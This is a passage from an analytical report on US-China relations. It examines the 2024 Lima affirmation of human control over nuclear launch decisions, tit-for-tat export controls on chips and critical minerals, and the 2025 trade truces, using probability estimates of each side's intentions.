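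Test results are the only addition on the list that a hostile government would probably have refused, but they were the hardest to arrange in May 2024. The American institute was barely six months old. US government laboratories had begun secret tests of one company's models for nuclear risks only the month before, and even an honest administration would not have shared those results with Beijing. Methods would have been easier to share. Fick's suggestion in June was along those lines, and it could have filled the agenda of a second meeting.

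## The statement on human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Pacific economies. They announced no second round of AI talks, but they agreed on one sentence supporting human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan later called it their governments' first substantive joint statement on the national security risks of AI.

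### The wording in English and Chinese

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published in English by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has almost the same sentence but uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The Chinese text, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control". It is the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance, and it commits Beijing to no less than the English does.

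The sentence does not mention AI, although all three texts place it in a passage about AI. Read literally, it also rules out a launch triggered by a simple rule-based program, which engineers could have built decades ago.

The two governments' accounts differed more in the sentences around the nuclear line. The White House added that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently. The main Chinese readout omitted both points, but less than four hours later the ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included them among the meeting's common understandings. Beijing had therefore accepted everything in the American version, though it left some of it to a supplementary text. The overview places the nuclear line in the middle, before the disputes over Taiwan and technology. This slightly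 weakens the Lowy Institute's suggestion that the line's late position in the main readout might reflect reluctance.

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House transcript. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

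### How China came to accept it

The United States, Britain and France had already made broader commitments. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the British and French commitment, which likewise covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Because they include "informing", these promises also cover the warnings and advice that reach a leader before the decision.

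On 2 May 2024, two weeks before the Geneva talks, State Department arms control official Paul Dean asked China and Russia to join the United States in committing to human control of nuclear weapons. He said Washington "would welcome a similar statement" from both, according to Fox News, and The Japan Times (2024) also reported the request. The delegations in Geneva probably did not discuss nuclear decisions, according to *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE. The White House later disclosed that China had refused to make the commitment, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that September.

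China refused again that month, at a summit in Seoul on military AI. At the first such summit, in The Hague in 2023, it had joined about 60 countries in a non-binding "call to action", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. The Seoul text, the Blueprint for Action, was also non-binding but more specific. One passage, quoted by Fortune (2024), called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The United States and 60 other countries endorsed the Blueprint, while China and 29 others did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*.

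In Lima a reporter asked Sullivan whether and how Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. He declined to speak for the Chinese and said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one. Comparing the texts suggests that Beijing moved less than it seems. The Seoul passage covers every action connected with nuclear use, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint also dealt with many other military uses of AI, so China may have objected to something else in it. And a statement by two presidents treats China as an equal, whereas the Blueprint came out of a summit that American partners had hosted.

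Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He says Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that an agreement with Washington would expose a difference with Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Sullivan has an interest in presenting his achievement as hard-won, but China's refusals during 2024 are consistent with his account.

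### What the sentence covers

The Lima sentence covers only decision-making, one of five functions of nuclear command systems that Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani list in an analysis for RSIS. The others are situational awareness, planning, force management and carrying out commands.

| Task | What AI might do | Lima sentence | US, British and French commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classify radar and satellite data as an attack | Left out | Covered |
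| Targeting advice | Rank targets and recommend a strike | Left out | Covered |
| Decision to use | Order a launch | Covered | Covered |
| Communications | Route the order to launch crews | Left out | Covered |
| Conventional forces | Choose and attack targets with ordinary weapons | Left out | Left out |

A warning system could mistake a satellite launch for a missile attack, and planning software could then recommend an immediate counterstrike. If the leader, with perhaps ten minutes to decide, approved it, both governments could truthfully say that a human made the decision.

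Mennesson and Harjani give several reasons to worry about the earlier steps. Engineers have very little data for training or testing such systems, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could tamper with the training data, for example so that a system ignores certain threats. People under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation because it seems more objective than a colleague's. The sentence does not specify how much time the human must have to decide or what information they must get from other sources.

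A crisis could also start with conventional weapons. If an autonomous drone attacked a radar that a country used to detect nuclear missiles, that country might fear that a nuclear strike was coming. The Lima sentence would not cover the drone's choice of target.

### Why no outsider can verify it

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show how a government decides to launch. In his essay, Sullivan contrasts missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, with algorithms, which are hard to count and harder to assess. Nuclear command systems are even harder to check, because governments isolate them and rarely disclose how they work. An inspector who learned how a launch order travels would also learn how to block or forge one, so even a government that kept its promise would refuse to let a rival inspect the system.

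Inspection would not verify human control for long either, since technicians could install different software the next day. Human control also depends largely on habit. If officers in exercises always approve what the software recommends, the software in effect determines the outcome, even though the written procedure still requires a person to decide. Foreign observers seldom see enough exercises to know whether this is happening.

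The only breach that everyone would see is an automatic launch, and by then the evidence would come too late to help. Until then, Washington could not tell whether China was keeping the promise. The pledge therefore builds little additional trust over time, unlike a promise to hand over documents every six months.

### The price for Washington

The United States gave up almost nothing, since it did not have to cancel a programme or change a procedure. It repeated part of its own policy but left out the duty to keep humans involved in informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In return, Biden got a diplomatic success in his last weeks in office, and Washington could tell the countries that had endorsed the Seoul text that it had persuaded China to accept part of that text.

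An American government that meant to exploit Chinese restraint would have made the same statement. If a benign government would make it with probability 0.95 and a hostile one with probability 0.9, a Chinese official who thought the American government had a 0.30 probability of being benign should raise that estimate to 0.31.

### The price for Beijing

China's nuclear build-up is the best reason to think that the statement might have required it to give something up. BusinessLIVE reported a Pentagon estimate that China had about 500 operational warheads in 2023 and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. The United States had 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,710. China had also tested hypersonic glide vehicles, begun building a new class of missile submarine and started regular nuclear-armed patrols at sea. Chinese academics called such Western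 assessments exaggerated and said that China's policy, including its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, had not changed.

Pentagon reports also describe Chinese efforts to be able to launch on warning, meaning to fire before incoming missiles land. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. In that time the defender has to detect the attack, check that it is real, decide how to respond and send the order, so software that speeds up any of these steps is attractive. But most of the time that software could save is in detection, checking and transmission, which the Lima sentence does not cover. China could automate almost all of a faster launch procedure and still have a person make the decision.

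The sentence does forbid one system that China might have had a use for, a machine that could retaliate without the country's leaders if a surprise attack killed them. China had more reason to want such a machine than the United States did, because its arsenal is smaller and its policy is to strike second. That reason is weakening as China adds warheads and puts more submarines on patrol, which makes it more likely that China could retaliate anyway.

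There is little sign that Beijing wanted automatic retaliation. The Communist Party guards its control over the armed forces closely, and a machine that could start a nuclear exchange without orders would take away the leadership's most important power. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that a US Defense Intelligence Agency report published weeks before Lima did not mention AI in its pages on China's nuclear forces. Beijing therefore ruled out something that US intelligence had not publicly accused it of planning.

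A government gives up less by forswearing an option it was unlikely to use, and almost nothing if it never wanted the option, whether or not its intentions are hostile. A hostile government may even have more reason to keep humans in charge, because a state that hopes to gain from nuclear threats must be able to call them off. The sentence is better evidence that Chinese leaders fear an accidental nuclear war than that they would not exploit American restraint.

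China probably gave up more diplomatically than militarily by agreeing to the statement. Deccan Herald reported that Chinese officials refused to discuss limits on their nuclear weapons when Sullivan proposed arms control talks in 2023. According to Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the two governments held official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but China broke them off in July 2024. Four months later, China accepted an American proposal on a nuclear subject. Sullivan said in Lima that one had to start with basic principles and build from there, so Beijing could expect more requests. If Sullivan's account is right, the agreement also showed a difference between China and Russia.

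A China building up its forces to coerce others would have disliked these consequences more than a China that wanted only a secure deterrent. But the timing limited the consequences, because an administration with about nine weeks left could not ask for much more. As a guess, a benign China would have agreed with probability 0.7 and a hostile one with probability 0.5. An American official who had put the probability of a benign China at 0.30 should then have raised it to about 0.38, a slightly larger shift than the Geneva meeting justified. An official who thought a hostile China was just as likely to agree as a benign one should not have changed the estimate.

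### Who would notice a breach, and who would punish it

The statement's wording makes it difficult for it to constrain either government, because the presidents affirmed the need for human control but did not promise to do anything. A government that automated its launch decision could claim that it still believed in human control and had made an exception.

An American breach would be easier to discover than a Chinese one. Congress funds American nuclear command systems and questions the officials who run them, and reporters write about both. Evidence of a Chinese breach would most likely come from a defector or a foreign spy, and a government that learned of it this way might keep quiet to protect the source.

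Members of Congress and voters would probably be angry with a president who let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but they would be just as angry without the statement, so it adds little to the political penalty. No Chinese institution could publicly punish Xi for the same thing. If either government broke the commitment, other countries could only complain. The other government could retaliate by putting its own forces on higher alert or automating them too, but that would increase its own danger.

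In its December 2025 resolution quoting the British and French commitment, the General Assembly also took note of the Lima affirmation and urged other states to make similar declarations. Because the resolution can be cited, openly abandoning the affirmation is slightly more embarrassing, but this does not affect a government that abandons it in secret.

### Reception in the two capitals

American reactions were warmer than the content of the sentence justified. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called it a big victory for Biden. An NPR report carried by The Public's Radio (2024) emphasised that China had never said this before. The CEPA article focused more on the negotiations, and its author was surprised that the two governments had held such detailed talks on the subject. China rarely discusses military affairs, and it had recently snubbed the US defence secretary over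 Taiwan. American officials may have learned more from the talks than from the sentence, since they could hear which formulations Beijing rejected and why. Sullivan did not say what they had learned.

Chinese officials published the sentence with very little comment, and the foreign ministry did not immediately answer questions from Reuters. The main Chinese readout discusses Taiwan, technology and China's right to development at length but does not explain the nuclear sentence. It gives more space to assurances it attributes to Biden, including that the United States did not seek a new Cold War or a change in China's political system, and that its alliances were not aimed at China. The White House readout does not contain these assurances. Beijing evidently valued them more than an American promise about nuclear launches, which it had little reason to doubt.

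### Talks, doctrine and law since Lima

The statement did not restart nuclear talks before Biden left office. Washington did not relax any protective measure in response, and it tightened chip controls again in early December.

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024, declares it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Lima statement is unlikely to have prompted this, because Congress had been working on the act since the spring. The act also covers how a nuclear order is carried out, which the Lima statement does not.

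The clearest test under Trump came in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, and China abstained. According to RSIS, Washington, London and Paris objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in these systems, and China's reasoning was similar.

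The votes suggest that both Washington and Beijing want to remain free to use AI in the parts of nuclear command that the Lima sentence omits. They do not show that any country had abandoned human control of launch decisions. Britain and France, for example, voted no while their own broader commitment stood.

The Trump administration was also more hostile to international rules on military AI in general. The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in November 2025 because it feared a "global governance regime" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). In February 2026 both the United States and China declined to sign the declaration of the next military AI summit, in Spain (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). A commission of experts had recommended a legally binding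 agreement on human control of nuclear use, but the summit text left out this recommendation (RSIS, 2026).

Trump raised nuclear weapons with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. He told reporters he had presented a proposal for "denuclearization" and received a very positive response, though he would not say that anybody had committed to it. The Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. In April, a State Department official said Washington had sent China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats told Davenport they could not confirm that any written proposal existed.

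Neither government appears to have published a doctrine or procedure for carrying out the Lima statement. In November 2026 Bessent reported a broader understanding that humans should take part in major military operations, but that is also only a general principle.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak: it repeated part of its existing policy | Weak, though closer to middling than at Bletchley or Geneva: some diplomatic exposure, and an option it probably never wanted |
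| Reception | Weak: Beijing published the sentence without comment and changed nothing | Weak: praise from Washington, followed by new chip controls |
| Durability | Middling: no public withdrawal under a new president, but nobody can confirm compliance | Middling: no public withdrawal through the trade dispute of 2025, but nobody can confirm compliance |
| Rival explanations | Weak: a departing president's wish for an agreement | Weak: fear of accidental war, and a calm change of administration in Washington |

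## Retaliation over chips and critical minerals, 2023 to October 2025

While American and Chinese diplomats negotiated a sentence about nuclear weapons, the two countries' commerce ministries were restricting what each could buy from the other. These restrictions were unfriendly, but they can still be evidence about intentions, because a government that could have retaliated harshly but did so mildly may not want a fight. China did most of the retaliating between 2023 and 2025, and several scholars have called its retaliation calibrated.

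### What restraint can show

The simplest rule for retaliation is tit-for-tat, in which a player begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. It offers limited reassurance, because the other side learns that it can end the punishment by stopping whatever caused it. Proportionate response is a looser rule, under which the retaliation may differ in kind from the provocation but should do about as much damage.

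Both rules assume that the two sides measure damage in the same way. If each side overrates the harm it suffers by a quarter and responds with what it believes is equal harm, a first action that does 1 unit of harm draws a response that does 1.25 units. The fifth action does 2.44 units, though neither side thinks it has escalated.

The purpose of a measure matters as well as its size. A measure meant as a warning does little damage and shows what a larger one would do. The sender wants the target to notice it, understand what would end it, and have time to respond. When the sender instead wants to take away a rival's ability to do something, it makes the measure as broad as possible and names no concession that would end it. American chip controls look much more like this second kind of measure than like warnings.

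Restraint is weak evidence of good intentions if a hostile government would also have held back. The Diplomat (2025) gives two reasons why a hostile China might have done so. Prolonged retaliation could hurt China more than the United States, and each mineral restriction pushes foreign buyers to find other suppliers. In *China's New Economic Weapons*, Medeiros and Polk (2025) also compiled a database of Chinese economic measures since 2018 and concluded that Beijing was careful at first for a third reason, that its legal tools were unfinished and its officials had little experience with them.

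Suppose, as a guess, that in 2023 a benign China would have answered an American control mildly with probability 0.8, and a hostile China, still building its tools for retaliation, with probability 0.7. An American official who put the chance of a benign China at 0.30 should then have raised it to 0.33 after a mild answer. Once the tools were ready, a hostile China might have answered mildly with probability only 0.3, and a mild answer would have raised the official's estimate from 0.30 to 0.53. Chinese restraint would therefore have been much stronger evidence of benign intent in 2025 than in 2023.

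### Why the minerals matter

China's advantage lies mostly in refining. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes nearly all primary gallium, a by-product of aluminium production. It supplies 60% of the world's germanium, according to *China’s germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*.

Manufacturers use gallium in lasers, LEDs and military radar. Fortune (2024) reported that they also need it for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. Germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared sensors, including those in weapon sights. Antimony goes into flame retardants, batteries and ammunition, and graphite mainly into batteries. Rare earths go into strong, heat-resistant magnets for electric motors, aircraft and guided missiles.

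The quantities of gallium and germanium involved are small, and so is the direct cost of losing them. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Geological Survey (USGS), estimated that a complete cut-off of both metals would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. That is about a hundredth of one per cent of the economy. More than 40% of the loss would fall on chip manufacturers. Prices would rise by over 150% for gallium and 26% for germanium, but the USGS attributed most of the damage to the lost supply itself. The US defence department had a stockpile of germanium but none of gallium, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited by the United Nations University.

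China has mostly controlled these materials through licences. An exporter has to apply for permission and name the buyer and the use, so Chinese officials learn which foreign factories depend on which materials. Officials can approve the application in a week, ask for more documents, or leave it unanswered, all without a public announcement. Beijing can therefore cut supply without admitting it and restore it without publicly backing down. This also makes licensing an unclear signal, since a buyer who has waited two months can't tell whether Beijing is punishing someone or the office is short of staff.

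### Mild answers in 2023

In March 2023, almost six months after the American chip controls of October 2022, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In May it declared that Micron had failed and barred operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecoms companies and banks, from buying its products. Medeiros and Polk treat this as apparent retaliation, though Micron had also lobbied Washington against a Chinese competitor. The ban was narrower than the American controls, which had covered a whole industry.

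In July 2023 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. *China's export control measures not a complete ban* (Zhong 2023, China Daily) reported its spokeswoman as saying that the rule was neither a ban nor aimed at any country, and that China had told the US and the EU in advance. The month's public notice and the earlier private notice gave buyers time to stock up, which is consistent with China intending the rule as a warning.

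Washington then tightened its own rules on 17 October 2023. BIS dropped the data-exchange speed test that Nvidia had designed the A800 to pass. It instead limited a chip's total processing power and its processing power per unit of area, so that buyers could not get round the rule by combining many small chips. It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and to dozens of other countries that might resell the chips.

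Three days later China announced licensing for several kinds of graphite. In December 2023 it banned exports of technology for processing rare earths, which Medeiros and Polk call a warning shot at American efforts to build a separate supply chain. American companies could still buy the refined materials.

China's retaliation does not seem to have slowed the American controls. Tit-for-tat works only if a rival's next move depends on one's own last move, and in October 2023 BIS was closing a gap in its own rules, which it would probably have done whatever Beijing had done about gallium.

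### The ban of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, two weeks after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the United States announced its third round of chip controls. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new restrictions on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Some rules applied to foreign-made equipment containing any amount of American chips.

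BIS gave two main aims: to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare, and to impair its development of a domestic chip industry. American officials had earlier described the purpose of the controls more narrowly. In April 2023 the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, said they were not designed to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation (Kot 2025, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*). BIS still justified both aims by the military uses of chips, but a Chinese official who had doubted Yellen could now cite an American document in support.

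China answered the next day with an order that took effect at once. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamond, and promised stricter checks on graphite (CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46*, 2024). It also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed these Chinese materials on to Americans. Within a week China opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

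Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, judged in *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US* (2024) that Beijing had "taken off the gloves". Beijing had replaced licences with a ban and given no notice. But the ban applied only to the United States, American companies could partly buy the materials elsewhere, and the USGS model suggests the cost was modest. China's response was harsher in form than its earlier ones but did less damage than the American package that provoked it, which was a serious attempt to hold back a strategic industry.

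The order mentions security and non-proliferation but not the American package, so it doesn't state what would end the ban. Washington could infer the connection from the date, but could not tell from the text whether Beijing wanted the whole package withdrawn, part of it, or only a promise of no further measures.

### From matching tariffs to rationing magnets

In February 2025 President Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods. Beijing responded by requiring export licences for tungsten and four other minerals, reviving an investigation of Google, and adding two American companies to its Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist of foreign firms. Medeiros and Polk found that 95% of the 38 listings up to March 2025 were of American firms involved in arms sales to Taiwan, and that most of these firms did no business in China. When Beijing listed defence subsidiaries of Boeing, it did not restrict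 the company's airliner sales.

The exchange escalated sharply in April. Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April, and after several rounds China's tariffs on American goods reached 125%. On 4 April MOFCOM began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, count 28 American companies added to China's export control list and 17 to the Unreliable Entity List around this time. They also distinguish controls aimed at the United States, such as the gallium ban, from controls that cover every country. The rare-earth licensing covered every country, so European and Japanese carmakers also had to apply.

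The Geneva trade truce of 12 May 2025 lowered tariffs, but each side soon accused the other of breaking it. On 13 May, the US Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips violated American export controls. According to Geopolitechs' *Why the U.S. Accused China of Breaking the Geneva Deal*, the department later softened this to a warning about the risks of using the chips, but China's commerce ministry replied that the guidance was as discriminatory as before. American officials complained that China was slow to approve rare-earth licences. Geopolitechs thought the delays might be Beijing's response to the guidance.

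In late May Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. This went considerably further than the December rules, which had covered such software only when the seller knew the buyer would use it for advanced chips. Trump accused China of violating the agreement. Beijing replied that the United States was the violator (Axios, *China accuses U.S. of violating trade truce*, 2025). MOFCOM said the software curbs and other measures "seriously violate the consensus" reached in Geneva (Fortune, 2025).

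A deal in London in June settled this dispute. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, China would review rare-earth licence applications faster and the United States would reverse its recent export controls. China could offer faster reviews as a concession because it had never formally refused to supply anyone.

### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed organisations. Until then, the restrictions did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it by name. BIS explained in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025) that listed companies could set up new subsidiaries faster than officials could add them to the list. The Treasury had long applied a similar 50% test to its financial sanctions.

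The rule adds together the stakes held by listed companies, so a firm is restricted if one listed company owns 35% of it and another owns 15%. An exporter who cannot find out who owns a customer has to resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a licence. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50%Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”* cites an estimate by the risk consultancy Kharon that the number of affected organisations could grow from about 3,400 to tens of thousands.

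The rule's timing was as provocative as its content. During the summer, the White House had reportedly told the Commerce Department not to issue new technology controls. After American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid in mid-September, Geopolitechs writes, Bessent seems to have said that Washington would not lift old restrictions but would not impose new ones. If so, the rule broke a spoken promise within two weeks. MOFCOM condemned it about an hour after publication.

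Trivium China (2025) concluded that the two governments had understood the same events differently. American officials saw small adjustments to existing measures. Chinese officials thought Washington was breaking a promise to suspend further trade actions, and they resented the ownership rule most. The American view has some basis, since BIS had been discussing changes to its lists for over a year. But BIS could hardly expect Beijing to see a rule that brought thousands of companies under control as a small adjustment.

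MOFCOM's wording was slightly more cautious in October than in June. On 12 October it complained that the United States had introduced a string of restrictions within 20 days of the Madrid talks, ignored China's "goodwill" and damaged the atmosphere. It urged Washington to adhere to what the two presidents had agreed by telephone. It did not cite any clause that the Affiliates Rule violated, and probably could not, because nobody had published one. China had also imposed a restriction between the Madrid talks and the rule. On 25 September MOFCOM barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to three American organisations.

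### China's rules of 9 October

Ten days after the Affiliates Rule, and a day after BIS added more companies to the Entity List, MOFCOM issued six proclamations. They covered rare earths, the equipment and technology for processing rare earths, lithium batteries, and superhard materials, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). China added five rare earths to the seven it already controlled.

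The largest change extended China's controls to goods made abroad. In December 2024 Beijing had told foreigners not to pass on Chinese minerals. Now a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products, even to a third country, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value or if it had made them with Chinese technology. China also adopted its own 50% ownership test, which White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes as a response to the American one. MOFCOM would decide case by case on exports for making the most advanced chips and for developing AI with possible military uses.

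MOFCOM denied that this was a ban. It said it would approve compliant exports for civilian use and the effect on supply chains would be very limited. It also accused Washington of a double standard, since the American control list had over 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* reports that the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan called China's ownership test reciprocal, not an escalation.

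The two governments disagreed about whether China had warned the Americans of the rules. MOFCOM said on 14 October that it had notified Washington through the export control dialogue the two ministries had set up in 2023. Jamison Greer, the US trade representative, had told Fox News that his government learned of the rules from public sources, and that Beijing then put off a telephone call. Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"* raised the possibility that the message had reached some American office and gone no further. A warning that never reaches the negotiators does little to reassure them, whoever is at fault.

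How far American officials should have revised their opinion of China after the October rules depends on what they thought had provoked the rules, so the dispute about Madrid matters a great deal. Suppose officials began with a 0.30 probability that China was benign, and thought a hostile China would issue such rules with probability 0.7. An official who regarded the rules as unprovoked might think a benign China would issue them with probability 0.2, and would then lower the probability that China was benign to 0.11. An official who accepted that Beijing felt betrayed might think a benign China would issue them with probability 0.6, and would lower it only to 0.27.

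### Did matching give way to escalation?

Money estimates exist for few of these measures, so the last column gives another indication of scale where necessary.

| Provocation | Answer | Delay in days | Answer compared with provocation | Scale of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 7 October 2022 | China opens its review of Micron, 31 March 2023 | 175 | Narrower | Part of one company's Chinese sales |
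| The same controls, and similar ones by US allies | Chinese licensing of gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 269 from the US controls | Narrower | $3.4 billion of US output, but only if exports stopped completely |
| New US chip limits, 17 October 2023 | Chinese licensing of graphite, 20 October 2023 | 3 | Narrower | One material, mainly for batteries |
| US chip package, 2 December 2024 | Chinese ban on four groups of materials, 3 December 2024 | 1 | Harsher in form, smaller in effect | About $3.4 billion of US output for gallium and germanium |
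| US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Chinese tariffs, and licensing of seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | 2 | Wider | Buyers in every country |
| Slow Chinese licences, May 2025 | US curbs on chip-design software, late May 2025 | No clear start | Hard to compare | Software for most of China's chip designers |
| Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Chinese rules on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials, 9 October 2025 | 10 | Wider | Many foreign-made goods with Chinese content |
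| China's October rules | US threat of a 100% tariff and controls on critical software, 10 October 2025 | 1 | Wider | Nearly all Chinese exports to the US |

The claim that China calibrated its retaliation holds up well for 2023. Each Chinese response was narrower than the American measure before it, and Beijing left companies a legal way to keep trading. The claim holds up fairly well for December 2024. In early 2025, Medeiros and Polk called China's practice "largely incremental and proportional" but warned that this was changing and that past conduct was no longer a precise guide.

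The turning point came in April 2025, when China matched the American tariffs and added an export control on materials that factories worldwide could not easily replace. Washington escalated too. Its tariffs were far out of proportion to anything Beijing had done to provoke them, and its software curbs and Affiliates Rule each widened an existing control during a truce.

By October, China's response had aims beyond retaliation. Trivium identified three motives: to retaliate, to gain leverage before a meeting between Trump and Xi, and to expand China's authority over global supply chains. It thought the third shocked Western officials. Chinese officials could hardly have designed so elaborate a system in the ten days after BIS acted, which included a long national holiday, so most of it was probably ready beforehand.

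Liu (2025), in *China's Long Economic War*, nevertheless calls the year's measures calibrated retaliation that kept room for negotiation, while also saying that China had discarded its earlier restraint. The start dates support her on negotiation. Beijing put off the widest provisions until 1 December, a month after the expected meeting between the presidents, which gave Washington time to make an offer. Both governments suspended their autumn measures that November. If Beijing had been trying to disable American industry, it would not have waited seven weeks, but a government can use a well-timed threat to coerce as easily as to defend itself.

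The two sides disagree partly because they use different baselines. American officials tended to compare each Chinese step with the American step just before it, which made October look like a huge escalation. Chinese officials compared China's steps with every American control since 2018 or 2022, and by that measure China was still behind. Kot sees the American shift from controls on particular military users to controls on the whole country as a major cause of escalation, which gives the Chinese comparison some support. He also argues that Xi's policy of merging civilian and military industry made targeted controls harder to maintain.

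Two policies in this period could count as reassurance by restraint: China's mild retaliation up to November 2024 and Washington's reported pause in new technology controls during the summer of 2025.

| | China's mild retaliation, 2023–24 | The American pause, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak: its tools were unfinished, and stronger measures would have hurt its own exporters | Weak: Washington could resume controls at any time |
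| Reception | Weak: the US went on to tighten its controls in December 2024 | Weak: China released rare earths, but as its side of the London deal |
| Durability | Middling: it lasted about 20 months | Weak: it ended within four months |
| Rival explanations | Weak: inexperience, and fear of driving buyers to other suppliers | Weak: American factories needed the magnets |

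## The trade truces of 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 each government had rules that could stop production lines in the other country. In a series of truces they agreed not to use most of these rules, first for 90 days at a time, then for a year, then for two months. Each government got something in return for what it gave up, so the truces are much harder to interpret than unilateral concessions, though officials on both sides presented them as goodwill.

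### Terms of the truces

In a joint statement on 12 May 2025, the United States and China each agreed to suspend 24 percentage points of their April tariffs for 90 days, keep the other 10 points, and remove later increases (White House, *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva*, 2025). China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The United States made no promise about export controls, so its guidance against Huawei's chips the next day and its curbs on chip-design software later that month did not violate the statement's text, even if Chinese officials thought they violated its spirit. China's promise was ambiguous because its April licensing of rare earths applied to every country, so Beijing could argue that it was not a measure against the United States.

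Under the London framework of June 2025, China agreed to issue licences faster and the United States agreed to withdraw its recent controls. The framework is harder to judge because the public learned its terms mainly from officials' remarks. The two governments met again in Stockholm in late July. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) mentions London only as a meeting. It returns to the Geneva commitments and extends the tariff suspension for another 90 days from 12 August.

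The Busan truce, which Trump and Xi agreed on 30 October 2025, was much larger. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. Washington would take 10 points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl and keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended. It would also suspend the Affiliates Rule and its measures against Chinese shipping for a year. China would suspend its October export controls and the retaliatory tariffs it had introduced since March, end its investigations of American chip companies, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans in each of the next three years. It would also grant American users and their suppliers general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

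China's notices eased its export controls less than the White House said. The White House described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. On 7 November, MOFCOM announced that it was suspending six notices from the previous month until 10 November 2026. Xinhua's Turkish-language *Çin İhracat Kontrol Önlemlerini Askıya Aldı* (2025) lists them by number. The licensing of seven rare earths since April 2025 stayed in force, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), a Romanian version of a Spanish agency report. MOFCOM separately suspended its December 2024 ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026.

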